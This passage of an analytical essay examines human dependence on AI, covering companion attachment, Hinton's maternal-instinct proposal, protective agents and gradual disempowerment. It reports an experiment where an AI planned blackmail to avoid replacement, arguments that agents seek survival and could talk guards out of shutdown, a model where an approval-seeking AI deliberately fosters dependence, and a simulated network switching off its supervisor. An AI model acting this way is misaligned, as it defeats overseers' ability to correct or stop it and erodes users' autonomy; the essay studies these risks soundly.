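A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* suggests that it is premature to call these users addicts. That label would make the argument from access look much weaker, since few people would defend a drug on the ground that its users had nothing else. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the psychologists Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 original studies of robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. They concluded that people form personally meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

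The result depends on strict definitions of attachment and problematic use. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay near the attachment figure, turns to it in distress, is upset by separation, and uses it as a secure base for exploring the world. Liking a chatbot and talking to it every evening is not enough to count as attachment. Problematic use means losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm. Someone who goes to a chatbot for reassurance may do none of these things.

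Loose measurement is a problem in this field. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, questioned whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that some scales of "AI dependence" adapt the symptoms of behavioral addiction and may confuse emotional with functional dependence. Ines might score high on such a scale because the chatbot manages her calendar.

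Still, some users may be addicted even though the 12 studies did not establish it. The reviewers' original search logs had not survived, so they reconstructed their set of sources, and they do not present it as exhaustive. By contrast, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' reported symptoms into addictions to role-play, companionship and endless questioning. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which users feel incomplete when they cannot reach an AI system. According to a summary from Harvard, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. The review mainly counts against the clinical labels, because closeness and distress at loss are enough for attachment in the everyday sense, and people who meet no definition of addiction can still find a chatbot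 very hard to give up.

Defenders also worry that a ban on AI companions would take the most from people with the least other company, without giving them human company instead. China's rules on AI companions, in force since July 15, 2026, forbid AI tools to induce emotional dependence or addiction and restrict AI romances involving children, but they do not ban companions outright. A therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful," a remark the article uses as its title. If a change in a companion's personality can cause grief, shutting it down would presumably cause more. This is a better argument against shutting down companions that people already have than against rules for new ones.

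### An adviser with something to sell

Unlike a paper map, a chatbot is built to adapt to each user, and the company that sells it may profit when people use it more. Hardwig's exceptions fit this worry, since he allows a layman to reject an expert who has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laymen than to fellow experts, who can test the argument for themselves. The company's interest is therefore most dangerous when Ines is least able to check the chatbot's answers.

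Defenders can answer that human advisers sell things too. Private dentists earn money from the fillings they recommend, and patients respond by getting second opinions and supporting licensing laws rather than giving up dentists. Ines can also ask a pharmacist or a rival company's chatbot her question about statins. But a second chatbot is a weaker check than a second dentist if both companies trained their models on similar text and tuned them to please.

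Advice is also better when it adapts to the person, and a doctor who ignored Ines's allergies would give worse advice. Adapting becomes a problem when a system tends to agree with her or flatter her at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. She can partly test for this by describing a quarrel the way Tomas would and seeing whether the chatbot now takes his side.

Raz's test already accounts for a seller's influence, because advice has no authority over Ines if commercial interests distort it so much that she acts worse by following it. But she may be unable to tell when this happens. Thousands of travelers can notice the same mistake on a map, whereas nobody else sees the answers she gets. Outside testers could ask a system the same questions while posing as many different users, and find a bias that no single user would. Until they have tested medical advice this way,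 she has much better grounds for trusting a chatbot about trains than about medicine, since with trains she finds out the same morning if it was wrong.

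## The view that depending on AI could keep people safe

At least three different proposals would have people depend on AI for their safety, and each relies on something different to protect them.

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known proposal. If AI comes to far exceed human abilities, he wants it to care for people as a mother cares for her baby, so that its care keeps them safe. Advocates of mutual dependence hope that humans and AI will need each other, so that each would hurt itself by harming the other. A protective personal agent is a more modest idea. Ines's agent might hold back a payment to a fraudster or warn her that two of her medicines clash. It doesn't have to care about her or need her, as long as she can check its work and replace it.

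### Hinton's mother and baby

In July 2025 Hinton still gave people the role of the parents. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview, he compared training an AI to raising a child, where the most important thing is to model good behavior. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August he reversed the roles. His argument, which he has repeated in talks and interviews since, has four steps:

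1. Capable AI agents will try to survive and to gain control, because both help them achieve almost any other goal.
2. People will therefore fail if they try to force much smarter agents to submit.
3. A mother moved by her baby is the only known case in which a much less capable being controls a much more capable one.
4. Developers should therefore build AI that cares about people, and cares about them more than about itself.

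Hinton thinks AI agents will develop a drive to survive even if nobody programs it. He told Zhao (2025), in the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that an agent with the goal of getting to America will work out that it must first reach an airport. He thinks an intelligent agent will likewise work out that it can't achieve anything if someone switches it off. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that at Ai4 Hinton named getting more control as the other goal that smart agents will quickly develop.

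Hinton's favorite evidence is an experiment in which researchers let an AI read emails showing that an engineer was having an affair, and told it that the engineer was about to replace it. The AI planned to blackmail him. This shows that a system can resist replacement in a staged emergency, but not that every capable agent will. Some of Hinton's colleagues doubt his whole account. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Andrew Ng shared a stage with Hinton in August 2026 and objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over.

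To show why submission would fail, Hinton asks people to imagine working for a playground of three-year-olds, whom any adult could easily get around. He also expects an off switch to fail, because a much smarter AI could persuade the person guarding the switch not to use it. For example, the AI might explain that the electricity would stop and people would starve. That threat works only if people already depend on the AI for electricity, so dependence makes his argument about the off switch more plausible.

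MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025) quotes Hinton's summary: "An assistant is someone you can fire. You can't fire your mother, thankfully." The word "thankfully" is surprising because the power to fire an assistant normally protects the employer. Hinton argues that nobody could really fire an assistant far cleverer than they were, so people would do better with a system that has no wish to harm them. If he is wrong, his proposal gives up a real safeguard in return for an uncertain one.

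The example of the mother is weaker than it looks, because a baby controls her only in a narrow sense. Its crying gets it fed, but it has no say in where the family lives or whether a doctor vaccinates it. Hinton seems to accept this. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, September 2026) reported his view that even a very benevolent superintelligent AI would often take control away from people, because that is how to get things done. People would then live under a guardian, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that this would leave them unfree however kindly the guardian treated them.

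The example also shows only that such a relationship can exist, not that engineers can copy it. Hinton himself says it took a huge amount of evolution to produce mothers who can't bear the sound of their babies crying and whose hormones reward them for being kind. He told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months and that everyone discussing the subject is guessing.

He is also not urging people to hand over control now. When Zhao asked whether he worried more about AI defying humans or about humans surrendering too much control, he said he worried more about AI seizing it. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His proposal is best read as a plan in case superintelligence arrives anyway.

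Hinton also expects caring AIs to guard people against rogue ones, since he thinks nothing else could. For this to work, the caring systems would also have to be stronger than the rogue ones. On the podcast, he said he hoped the people with the most resources would build the caring ones.

### Whether a machine could care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, agrees and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it behaves once its incentives change. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes researchers who agree with Thagard but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because a machine's display of emotion would also be strategic.

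Hinton answered part of this on the podcast, before he made the proposal. He separates the bodily side of an emotion from its effect on thought and behavior. When he is embarrassed, he goes red and also avoids the situation in future. A robot wouldn't blush, but he thinks it could have the effects on thought and behavior.

This reply is reasonable as far as safety is concerned, because a machine that reliably put people's interests ahead of its own would protect them whether or not it felt anything. But a version of Thagard's objection still applies. An AI might be able to rewrite its own code more easily than a mother can change her hormones, so something has to keep its care for people from changing.

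In his interview with Zhao, Hinton argued that an AI that cared about people would choose to keep caring. Most mothers, he said, would refuse an offer to switch off their maternal instincts because they would see that it would be bad for the baby. An AI that cared about people would refuse for the same reason. The argument is sound for changes the AI chooses, since an agent can only judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. But this would also preserve goals that are slightly wrong. An AI that cared about people's comfort but not their freedom would not want to correct that. The argument also does not cover changes that nobody chose, such as a side effect of later training. Hinton now seems less sure. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems able to change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate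 Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

Boran also calls the metaphor sexist, because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Hinton could say "parent" or "carer" instead of "mother" without changing his argument. He would find it harder to answer her point that the idea of maternal instinct is contested and doesn't match the varied ways people experience birth and caregiving. If care varies that much among humans, the one model Hinton has is less dependable than he suggests.

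### Attachment to a machine is no evidence that it cares

Hinton's argument depends on the AI caring about people, and people's attachment to the AI is no evidence that it does. A baby is safe because its mother responds when it cries, and its love for her would not protect it if she felt nothing for it. Infants also become attached to parents who neglect or hurt them. Ines may feel calmer after every evening with her chatbot and miss it badly during an outage, but this is evidence only of her own feelings. Likewise, people who strongly agree on Chen and colleagues' questionnaire that the AI genuinely cares about them are reporting only their own belief.

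Kind words from the chatbot are weak evidence too. Language models learn from text in which people comfort each other, and companies can train them to sound warm. A better test would be how a system acts when helping Ines conflicts with another goal its developers gave it, preferably when it has no sign that anyone is watching. For example, researchers could train a chatbot to keep conversations going and then see whether it still tells an exhausted user to go to bed. Hinton doesn't think current systems would do well. He told an interviewer in September 2026 that "their main concern is not our well-being" but whatever goal people give them, as Ma reports.

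Attachment could even make people less safe. People who bond with a system before anyone knows whether it cares about them will be reluctant to replace it if it turns out not to.

### Guardrails in place of instincts

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains LeCun's approach, "objective-driven AI", in which engineers would wire a system so that it can act only to achieve specific goals, within strict guardrails. The guardrails would include subservience to humans and empathy, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks such rules would do for machines what instincts do for animals.

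Hinton thinks people will fail to keep a much smarter system subservient, and LeCun disagrees. LeCun could make a good case that the adult in Hinton's playground has a reason to get around the children because she had wishes of her own before she took the job. A system that can't pursue anything outside its assigned goals might have no such reason.

But engineers would have to know how to build a system like that. Hinton points out that programmers can change what ordinary software does by editing a few lines, whereas developers of a neural network write only the code for learning, and the network learns the rest from data. Some guardrails are also much easier to specify than others. Engineers can define a collision fairly precisely, but a rule against manipulating Ines would need a definition of manipulation, and people disagree about what that is.

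### An experiment in preserving care

In November 2025 an interviewer asked Hinton whether anyone had started work on his proposal, and he answered "Not really." *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes an attempt to train small neural networks to put another person's need ahead of their own reward. Balogh argued that a machine must learn to care before it can be anyone's mother, and so reversed Hinton's roles. The learning network is the child, and the mother is a supervising network that is removed when training ends.

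The child acts in a simulated world where people get thirsty. At each step, a request for water arrives with probability one half, and the child has two steps to meet it. Bringing clean water earns 3 points of thanks, but the child can also earn points by ignoring the request and doing a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it before serving anyone.

Penalizing the child for harm doesn't reliably work. The child gains more from neglect whenever its own task is worth more than the thanks and the penalty combined, so a penalty of 100 points fails once the task is worth more than 103. Balogh used a veto instead. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how well it protects the other person. If any action scores at least 0.5, the child can choose only from the actions that do. It chooses among those based on its own reward, but no reward,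 however large, lets it take a forbidden action.

The scores also have to reflect an action's later effects. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child harms nobody by spending one more step on its own task, but it then has too little time left to help safely. That choice scores only 0.2, and replacing the water is the only action that passes.

In tests with water requests and spoken replies, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes, even though they had gone on learning after training in care. Scores learned in a world with two people also worked unchanged in a world with 128. Balogh found two conditions for this success:

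- Something outside the child's own goals has to supply the concern for others. When a network's reward didn't depend on what happened to the thirsty person, reversing every label for harm made no difference to what it learned.
- The scores have to come mainly from what happens to that person. If a source that approved of everything supplied at least 37.5% of the training weight, the scores could drift until the veto allowed neglect.

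The experiment supports Hinton's claim that an AI's care for people doesn't have to depend on its abilities or its other rewards, at least in a tiny world with known rules, but it doesn't support his claim that a caring AI would choose to stay that way. The veto held because the child had no way to remove it, and Balogh says there is no general result on whether the child would keep it if given the choice. In this respect, the design is more like LeCun's guardrails than a maternal instinct.

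Balogh also tested letting the child switch the mother off during training. When the reward for caring was less than about 82% of the reward for the child's own task, the child did better by switching her off. In simulations with a much more tempting task, it often switched her off. The veto protected thirsty strangers but not the supervisor, and people would be in the supervisor's position while training a more capable AI.

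### Babies grow up

A mother looks after a baby partly so that it will eventually manage without her. Hinton's proposal has no obvious counterpart to this goal, because people would never catch up with a superintelligent AI.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian both treat independence as central to caregiving. As Rousse summarizes their work, Gopnik holds that a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for themselves rather than aiming at a fixed outcome. Christian sees AI training as moving toward this kind of relationship. Engineers first wrote out a system's behavior by hand, then designed rewards for it, then had it learn from human demonstrations, and later from people's judgments about which of its answers were better. He compares this to raising a child who must eventually act alone in a changing world. He expects the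 roles to reverse once AI becomes more capable than people, and worries that it might then spoil them and leave them passive.

Hinton has a partial reply. He told Zhao that mothers still want a disabled child to do as well as it can, even if the child will never be as clever as they are. In a talk in Toronto in April 2026, covered in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he showed a slide saying that caring AIs would want people to realize "their full but rather limited potential". So care doesn't require the child to become the parent's equal. But good parents of a disabled child usually also help the child make as many decisions as possible, such as how to spend money or where to live. By Gopnik's standard, a caring AI would owe adults at least as much help in making their own decisions.

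An agent that cared for Ines in Gopnik's sense might ask what she wanted to say to Tomas, or sometimes decline to write a difficult message for her, whereas one designed only to keep her comfortable would write them all. Christian thinks carers must often act against what a person wants now for that person's own good. That is plausible for a parent and a toddler, but riskier for an AI and an adult. Parents' authority ends when a child grows up, and courts can remove it earlier if they abuse it, but nobody has explained what would end an AI's authority over adults, who would never outgrow it.

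Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford and a longtime friend of Hinton's, rejects the framing for a related reason. Boran reports that she wants "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. Hinton would presumably reply that people will soon be unable to exercise that kind of control. They disagree partly about what AI will become, since Li describes it as a tool, while Hinton expects agents with goals of their own.

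### If humans and AI need each other

People could try to avoid relying on an AI's goodwill by making sure it needs them. As long as an AI depends on humans to run power stations, repair machines or supply something it can't get elsewhere, it has a reason to keep them alive and cooperative, even if it doesn't care about them.

However, AI's need for people may not last. Farmers kept millions of horses for plowing, but far fewer once they had tractors. Similarly, an AI that doesn't care about people has a reason to keep them only while replacing them costs more than keeping them, and better robots and cheaper computing would lower that cost. Hinton described this to Zhao as the risk that AI "won't need us anymore" once it is smarter than people.

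Engineers might try to make AI's need for people permanent, for instance by designing data centers to shut down unless human operators regularly approve their operation. If Hinton is right that capable agents seek survival and control, they would have a strong reason to bypass this requirement or persuade the operators to remove it. Companies would also be tempted to remove it, because a system that stops whenever a person is late is expensive to run. Even a lasting need would protect only the people whom the AI needed, and a small, obedient workforce could be enough. Mutual dependence is therefore better as a way to gain time than as a permanent safeguard.

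Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, propose a symbiosis based on shared values instead of need. They argue that a superintelligent AI would have no good reason to keep values that humans had imposed on it, so humans and AI should work out values together and both should change. As a safeguard, humans would keep the final decision, helped by automated tools that find and explain where a system's values differ from theirs. Developers would also give AI a sense of self and empathy early on, while people can still control it, so that it understands harm to others by comparing it with its own experience. Under their draft principles, humans would respect an AI's privacy, AI would ensure people's safety, and each would trust the other.

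Zeng and colleagues admit there is "no guarantee" that superintelligent AI will live in harmony with people. They add that the whole arrangement would fail if either side failed. They don't explain how humans would keep the final decision once they could no longer follow the AI's reasoning. At that point people would be relying on the empathy developers had built in earlier, so the proposal faces much the same difficulty as Hinton's. But it would require more of people, who would have to revise their own values and accept duties toward AI.

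### An agent that stands guard

The case for protective personal agents begins with the fact that attackers can use AI too. Buntz reports that in August 2026 Hinton described University of Toronto research on a new type of computer worm. A conventional worm looks for the same security flaw on every machine, whereas this one uses language models to find new flaws as it spreads. Ines can't defend her laptop against that by hand. She is also outmatched if a fraudster can send her a hundred convincing messages, each adapted to her replies. An agent that never gets tired could check whether a call really came from her bank, or notice that a new invoice from her builder has a different account number. Such agents don't require superintelligence or any theory of what a machine feels.

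Fraud is the easiest case, because Ines and her agent have the same goal and can usually agree afterwards about whether a payment was fraudulent. Manipulation is harder to recognize. A message from Tomas that makes her feel guilty might be manipulative or a fair complaint. Hiding it would influence her view of their relationship more than the message itself would. The agent would do better to show her the message, with a warning if she has asked for one.

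Protecting Ines from her own mistakes is harder still, because the agent has to act against what she wants at that moment. She can make this acceptable by setting a rule in advance, when she is calm. For example, she could ask the agent to hold any payment over £500 to a new recipient for a day, then send it if she still wants to. Delaying an honest payment by a day is usually a small nuisance, while blocking it permanently might cost her the deposit on a flat. It would be very different for the agent to decide for itself that lending money to her sister was a mistake, because that depends on what Ines values and not only on facts the agent might know better.

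This protection also creates a risk. To stop fraud, the agent must read Ines's messages and have some power over her money, so anyone who takes control of the agent gains the same access. Hinton told Zhao that agents able to buy things with a person's credit card are much more worrying than systems that only make suggestions. The company behind the agent might also have it block a rival's offers along with scams, and Ines would rarely know what she had missed.

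She can reduce these risks if the agent keeps a record of everything it blocks, and if her bank runs separate checks that the agent can't switch off. She also needs to be able to dismiss the agent, a power Hinton expects people to lose over much smarter systems. She still has that power over an ordinary agent in 2026, but it becomes less useful as she grows more dependent. If leaving the agent would take weeks of work, or if she has forgotten how to recognize a scam without it, she may keep it even after she stops trusting it.

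## The view that dependence weakens human control of AI

Ines may keep an agent she no longer trusts because leaving it would be too hard. Some critics of dependence fear that whole societies could end up in the same position. Nobody can yet guarantee that an AI system will behave well in every situation, so safety depends partly on people noticing when a system goes wrong, refusing what it proposes, and switching it off if necessary. These critics argue that dependence weakens all three abilities. People who no longer do a task themselves get worse at spotting errors in it, and people who have accepted many good suggestions rarely refuse the next one. Once a system runs payrolls and hospital rotas, switching it off even for a day is disruptive.

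Dependence on AI can weaken human control even if nobody makes a foolish choice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how people and institutions might hand over decisions one at a time, each for a good reason, until they have weakened the institutions through which they could challenge those decisions. According to the paper, the existential danger comes when people permanently lose the means of changing an AI's goals, rules or authority. On this account, dependence isn't disempowerment by itself, and people don't need to supervise everything an AI does.

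### How an adviser gains control

Asking a person to approve each step an AI agent takes may not keep her in charge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who get too many requests may start approving them without really checking them. If Ines's agent asks her to confirm forty actions a day, she will probably soon tap "yes" without reading the requests. She will still formally have the authority, and she will get the blame if something goes wrong.

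An AI that only gives advice can also gain control. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't find the route alone. Her goals are the same, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

Oberman turns this into a simple model. Reliance, written ε, is the fraction of a person's behavior that follows the advice, and it changes after every message:

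new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it. If η is 0.01 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, someone who starts at zero follows the advice about 63% of the time after 100 messages. If δ is also 0.01, her reliance eventually settles at one half.

The model also shows when an AI rewarded for users' approval would gain by deliberately building reliance. In Oberman's example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than the best answer, so it lowers approval by 0.1 points now. It also raises reliance by one percentage point. Because reliant users second-guess less, this adds 0.01 points in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The gain totals about 0.097 points over 14 later rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and 0.102 over 15, which is more. The AI's best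 strategy is therefore to give the most helpful answer throughout a fifteen-round session, but to start a sixteen-round session by building dependence.

A safety test of single answers before launch would miss this incentive, because it depends on how long the relationship lasts. But this is a proof about a model, not a measurement of real users. In the model, people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. That leaves out a driver who hears the suggested turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and picks a third route. The model also leaves out the loss of skill.

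### Russell on lost know-how

Loss of skill is central to enfeeblement, the danger that Stuart Russell described in *Human Compatible* (2019). He feared that people would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase that Rousse quotes.

Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. They had to, because society would break down if a generation didn't learn how to grow food, treat the sick and repair machines. If AI did all this work, people would lose the main practical reason to learn.

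The loss would be hard to reverse because much know-how passes from person to person. Suppose new nurses at Ines's hospital never learn to judge how ill a patient is without an AI system. For some years, older nurses can step in when the system fails. Once they retire, nobody on the ward can make that judgment unaided or teach others to. The hospital could try to relearn the skill from textbooks or from the AI, but learning from the AI doesn't help if people have come to doubt its judgment.

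Human skills may start to decline before AI can replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and students have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. The resulting shortage of skilled people then increases the need for AI.

One objection is that people would go on learning out of curiosity. Russell replies that scientific curiosity is partly a product of culture, built up over thousands of years in part because it was useful, and that it could decay once it stopped being useful. He thinks the remedy must be cultural as well as technical, and admits that he doesn't have one.

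A better objection is that a civilization doesn't need everyone to keep every skill. Few people can run a power station, and the rest manage well. A few thousand specialists who regularly practiced without AI might preserve enough knowledge to take over in an emergency. But somebody would have to pay them to practice skills that seemed obsolete, perhaps for decades, and the public would have to believe them when they said the AI was wrong. Enfeeblement therefore seems avoidable, but probably only with deliberate effort.

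### Sparrow on living at a superior's discretion

People could lose their freedom even if they kept all their skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Robert Sparrow argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the computers were kind.

Sparrow relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy which holds that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, calls such power domination, and it exists whether or not anyone uses it. A slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start tomorrow. Hinton's motherly AI wouldn't satisfy Sparrow because it would still have this kind of power over people.

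Pettit thinks a government can interfere in people's choices without dominating them, provided that they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. But Sparrow notes that people who worry about superintelligent AI generally assume it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, humans could rely only on its goodwill and would have good reason to flatter it.

Engineers might try to guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that people would still be unfree if the AI had the power to harm them. He thinks they would be free only if the AI's design made it unable to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such an AI.

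Many people will find this standard too strict. If an AI were certain to behave well, most of them would care much more about cures for their diseases than about its unused power. Sparrow himself accepts that people might have reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, as long as they recognize what they are giving up.

Oberman's model helps show what the disagreement is about. He measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says, an idea he takes from Pettit. But his overall measure of her loss also gives credit for an adviser's help. Ines could therefore be better off overall even though she can guarantee less for herself. Sparrow cares about that reduction in what she can guarantee, while someone who values only well-being would look at the overall result.

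Sparrow's argument is weak when applied to an ordinary agent that Ines can dismiss. It applies better to the company that supplies the agent, if the company can change the agent overnight and Ines has no way to object and no practical way to leave.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI ruling them or even seeking power. They think governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these systems need people to function.

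Governments need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies need workers and customers. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Even a harmful custom eventually dies out if it ruins the people who follow it.

If AI does the work, this pressure fades. Companies that insist on human oversight fall behind those that don't, and governments face similar competition from each other. A state that can tax AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their people.

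The obvious remedies can create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. They may grow richer while losing their say over what happens. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Delegating personal decisions to AI would contribute to this process mainly by weakening deliberate pressure. If Ines lets her agent choose her groceries and electricity supplier, grocers and electricity companies have more reason to appeal to the agent than to her. If it writes her complaint to the council and the council's agent answers, officials may never learn that she is angry. She might also ask it how to vote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let language models form their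 opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and reason less independently. Any deference to the AI would make this worse, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some users treat the AI as an authority figure.

But personal dependence isn't the main driver of gradual disempowerment. If Ines gave up her agent tomorrow, her hospital would still have the same financial reasons to replace its staff. We therefore learn little about whether gradual disempowerment will happen from evidence that people are attached to chatbots, and would learn much more from evidence about jobs, taxes and armies.

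In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that would slow the decline. He thinks people would fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. People who feel that something is taking away their freedom often try to win it back. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths, which makes a single, smooth worldwide decline less likely.

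This is a good objection to the idea that people would lose control without noticing or resisting, but a weaker reason to think they would keep control. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also think AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grow. Jedlička grants that the machine breakers often had little lasting direct effect, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. If he is right that people will resist, their resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need them.

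### Who would defend a faulty system

Some people would also defend AI systems that others wanted to withdraw. Jedlička expects AI companies, their employees and the businesses that depend on them to form a political bloc, which he calls "AI-loyalist". People who have bonded with AI could join it. These bonds may form quickly. He cites a study in which children became strongly attached within days to robots that couldn't speak.

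Suppose two million people use an AI companion and a regulator finds that it gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000. Withdrawing the companion would protect about 200 people, but nobody knows which ones, so they can't campaign for their own protection. The other users know what they would lose, and many would write to their representatives. Protests can work. When users objected to losing GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days.

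Companies may resist for less emotional reasons. Jedlička notes that technologies often become hard to replace because of sunk costs, routines and the need to fit in with everyone else, even when they aren't the best available. A bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks around one AI system may keep it despite a known fault rather than spend a year replacing it. If most banks use the same system, a regulator who orders them all to stop using it could cause more harm than the fault does.

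Resistance to withdrawing an AI system isn't always a mistake, since a withdrawal can hurt people who were using the system safely. Resistance also doesn't always succeed. Drug companies withdraw medicines that patients rely on, and carmakers recall cars that people need to get to work. But this is much easier when a doctor can prescribe another drug or a garage can lend another car. The political argument is therefore most worrying for AI systems without a ready substitute, which may include a companion that someone has confided in for years.

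### Millions of questions, a few providers

Dependence also gives influence to whoever builds the systems. Suppose five million people a year ask one chatbot whether to leave their partner, and a small bias in the model leads 2% of them to leave when they would otherwise have stayed. The bias would cause 100,000 separations a year. Friends give biased advice too, but their biases differ and partly cancel out. A popular model could push millions of people in the same direction without any single user noticing.

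This could happen with or without anyone intending it. Owners already shape the views their models express. Jedlička mentions that Elon Musk and his company xAI promoted their chatbot Grok as "anti-woke", and that some Chinese models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions. He adds that early choices about training can carry over into later models.

AI experts take the concentration of power seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 about 24 risks. On average, those who rated power centralization gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, and the collapse of democracy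 worldwide.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth in severity. This is some evidence that personal dependence is not a major danger in the next few years. It is weaker evidence about slower effects, because the survey only covered the period to 2030. The experts' percentages are judgments rather than measured frequencies, and the result on power centralization is only indirect evidence about advice because the experts were asked about wealth and control of powerful AI in general.

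### Power grids and courts

Defenders of reliance can reply that people already depend on systems they neither understand nor control. Ines can't generate her own electricity or enforce her own contracts, but regulators can fine the power company, she can appeal against a court's decision, and she can leave a service that has competitors. On this view, people need accountability, competition and the option to leave more than they need independence.

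The reply fits Pettit's theory well, since he objects only to power that people can't contest. It also shows that dependence can be safe without all three protections. Most households have only one set of power lines, so accountability has to provide most of the protection.

Saeri and colleagues note that aviation, medicine and nuclear power have mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability, whereas such protections for AI are just beginning or don't exist. This gap is a reason to build them, but it doesn't show that dependence on AI can never be tolerable.

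However, the people who run the grids and courts can strike, resign or report wrongdoing. If AI replaced them, these institutions would lose some of the checks that make them safe to depend on. The regulators who oversee AI might come to rely on it too. Oberman raises this problem for his own proposal to cap an AI's influence from outside, because the people who enforce the cap are also users. Competition might not help much if customers prefer whichever agent requires the least from them.

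An AI that cared for people in Gopnik's sense could instead help them keep their abilities, for instance by asking Ines to judge a patient's condition before it gave its own view. A hospital could also run regular shifts without AI, much as it holds fire drills. Both measures are technically simple and would address much of Russell's worry. But people are often tired and want the task done, and Rousse complains that current systems mostly cater to such immediate wishes.

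### If the AI is well aligned

The argument about resistance to withdrawal is much weaker if an AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people it serves want. It matters little if people resist losing a system that has no serious fault. An AI that wasn't trying to win approval would also have no incentive to make its users dependent, though they might still stop checking it because it was usually right.

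Enfeeblement is harder to rule out. An AI that does whatever people ask would let their skills fade, since people often ask it to spare them effort. An AI that looked after their long-term interests could keep them in practice, but it would sometimes have to go against their wishes. Sparrow would then ask whether people could overrule it. His argument applies even if the AI behaves well, so only a real power to contest or dismiss the AI would meet his objection.

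Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent gradual disempowerment. One system might cut a hospital's costs and another might raise a government's revenue, each as intended, but together they could leave both institutions with little need for people. AI systems that represented ordinary citizens would help, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could do this.

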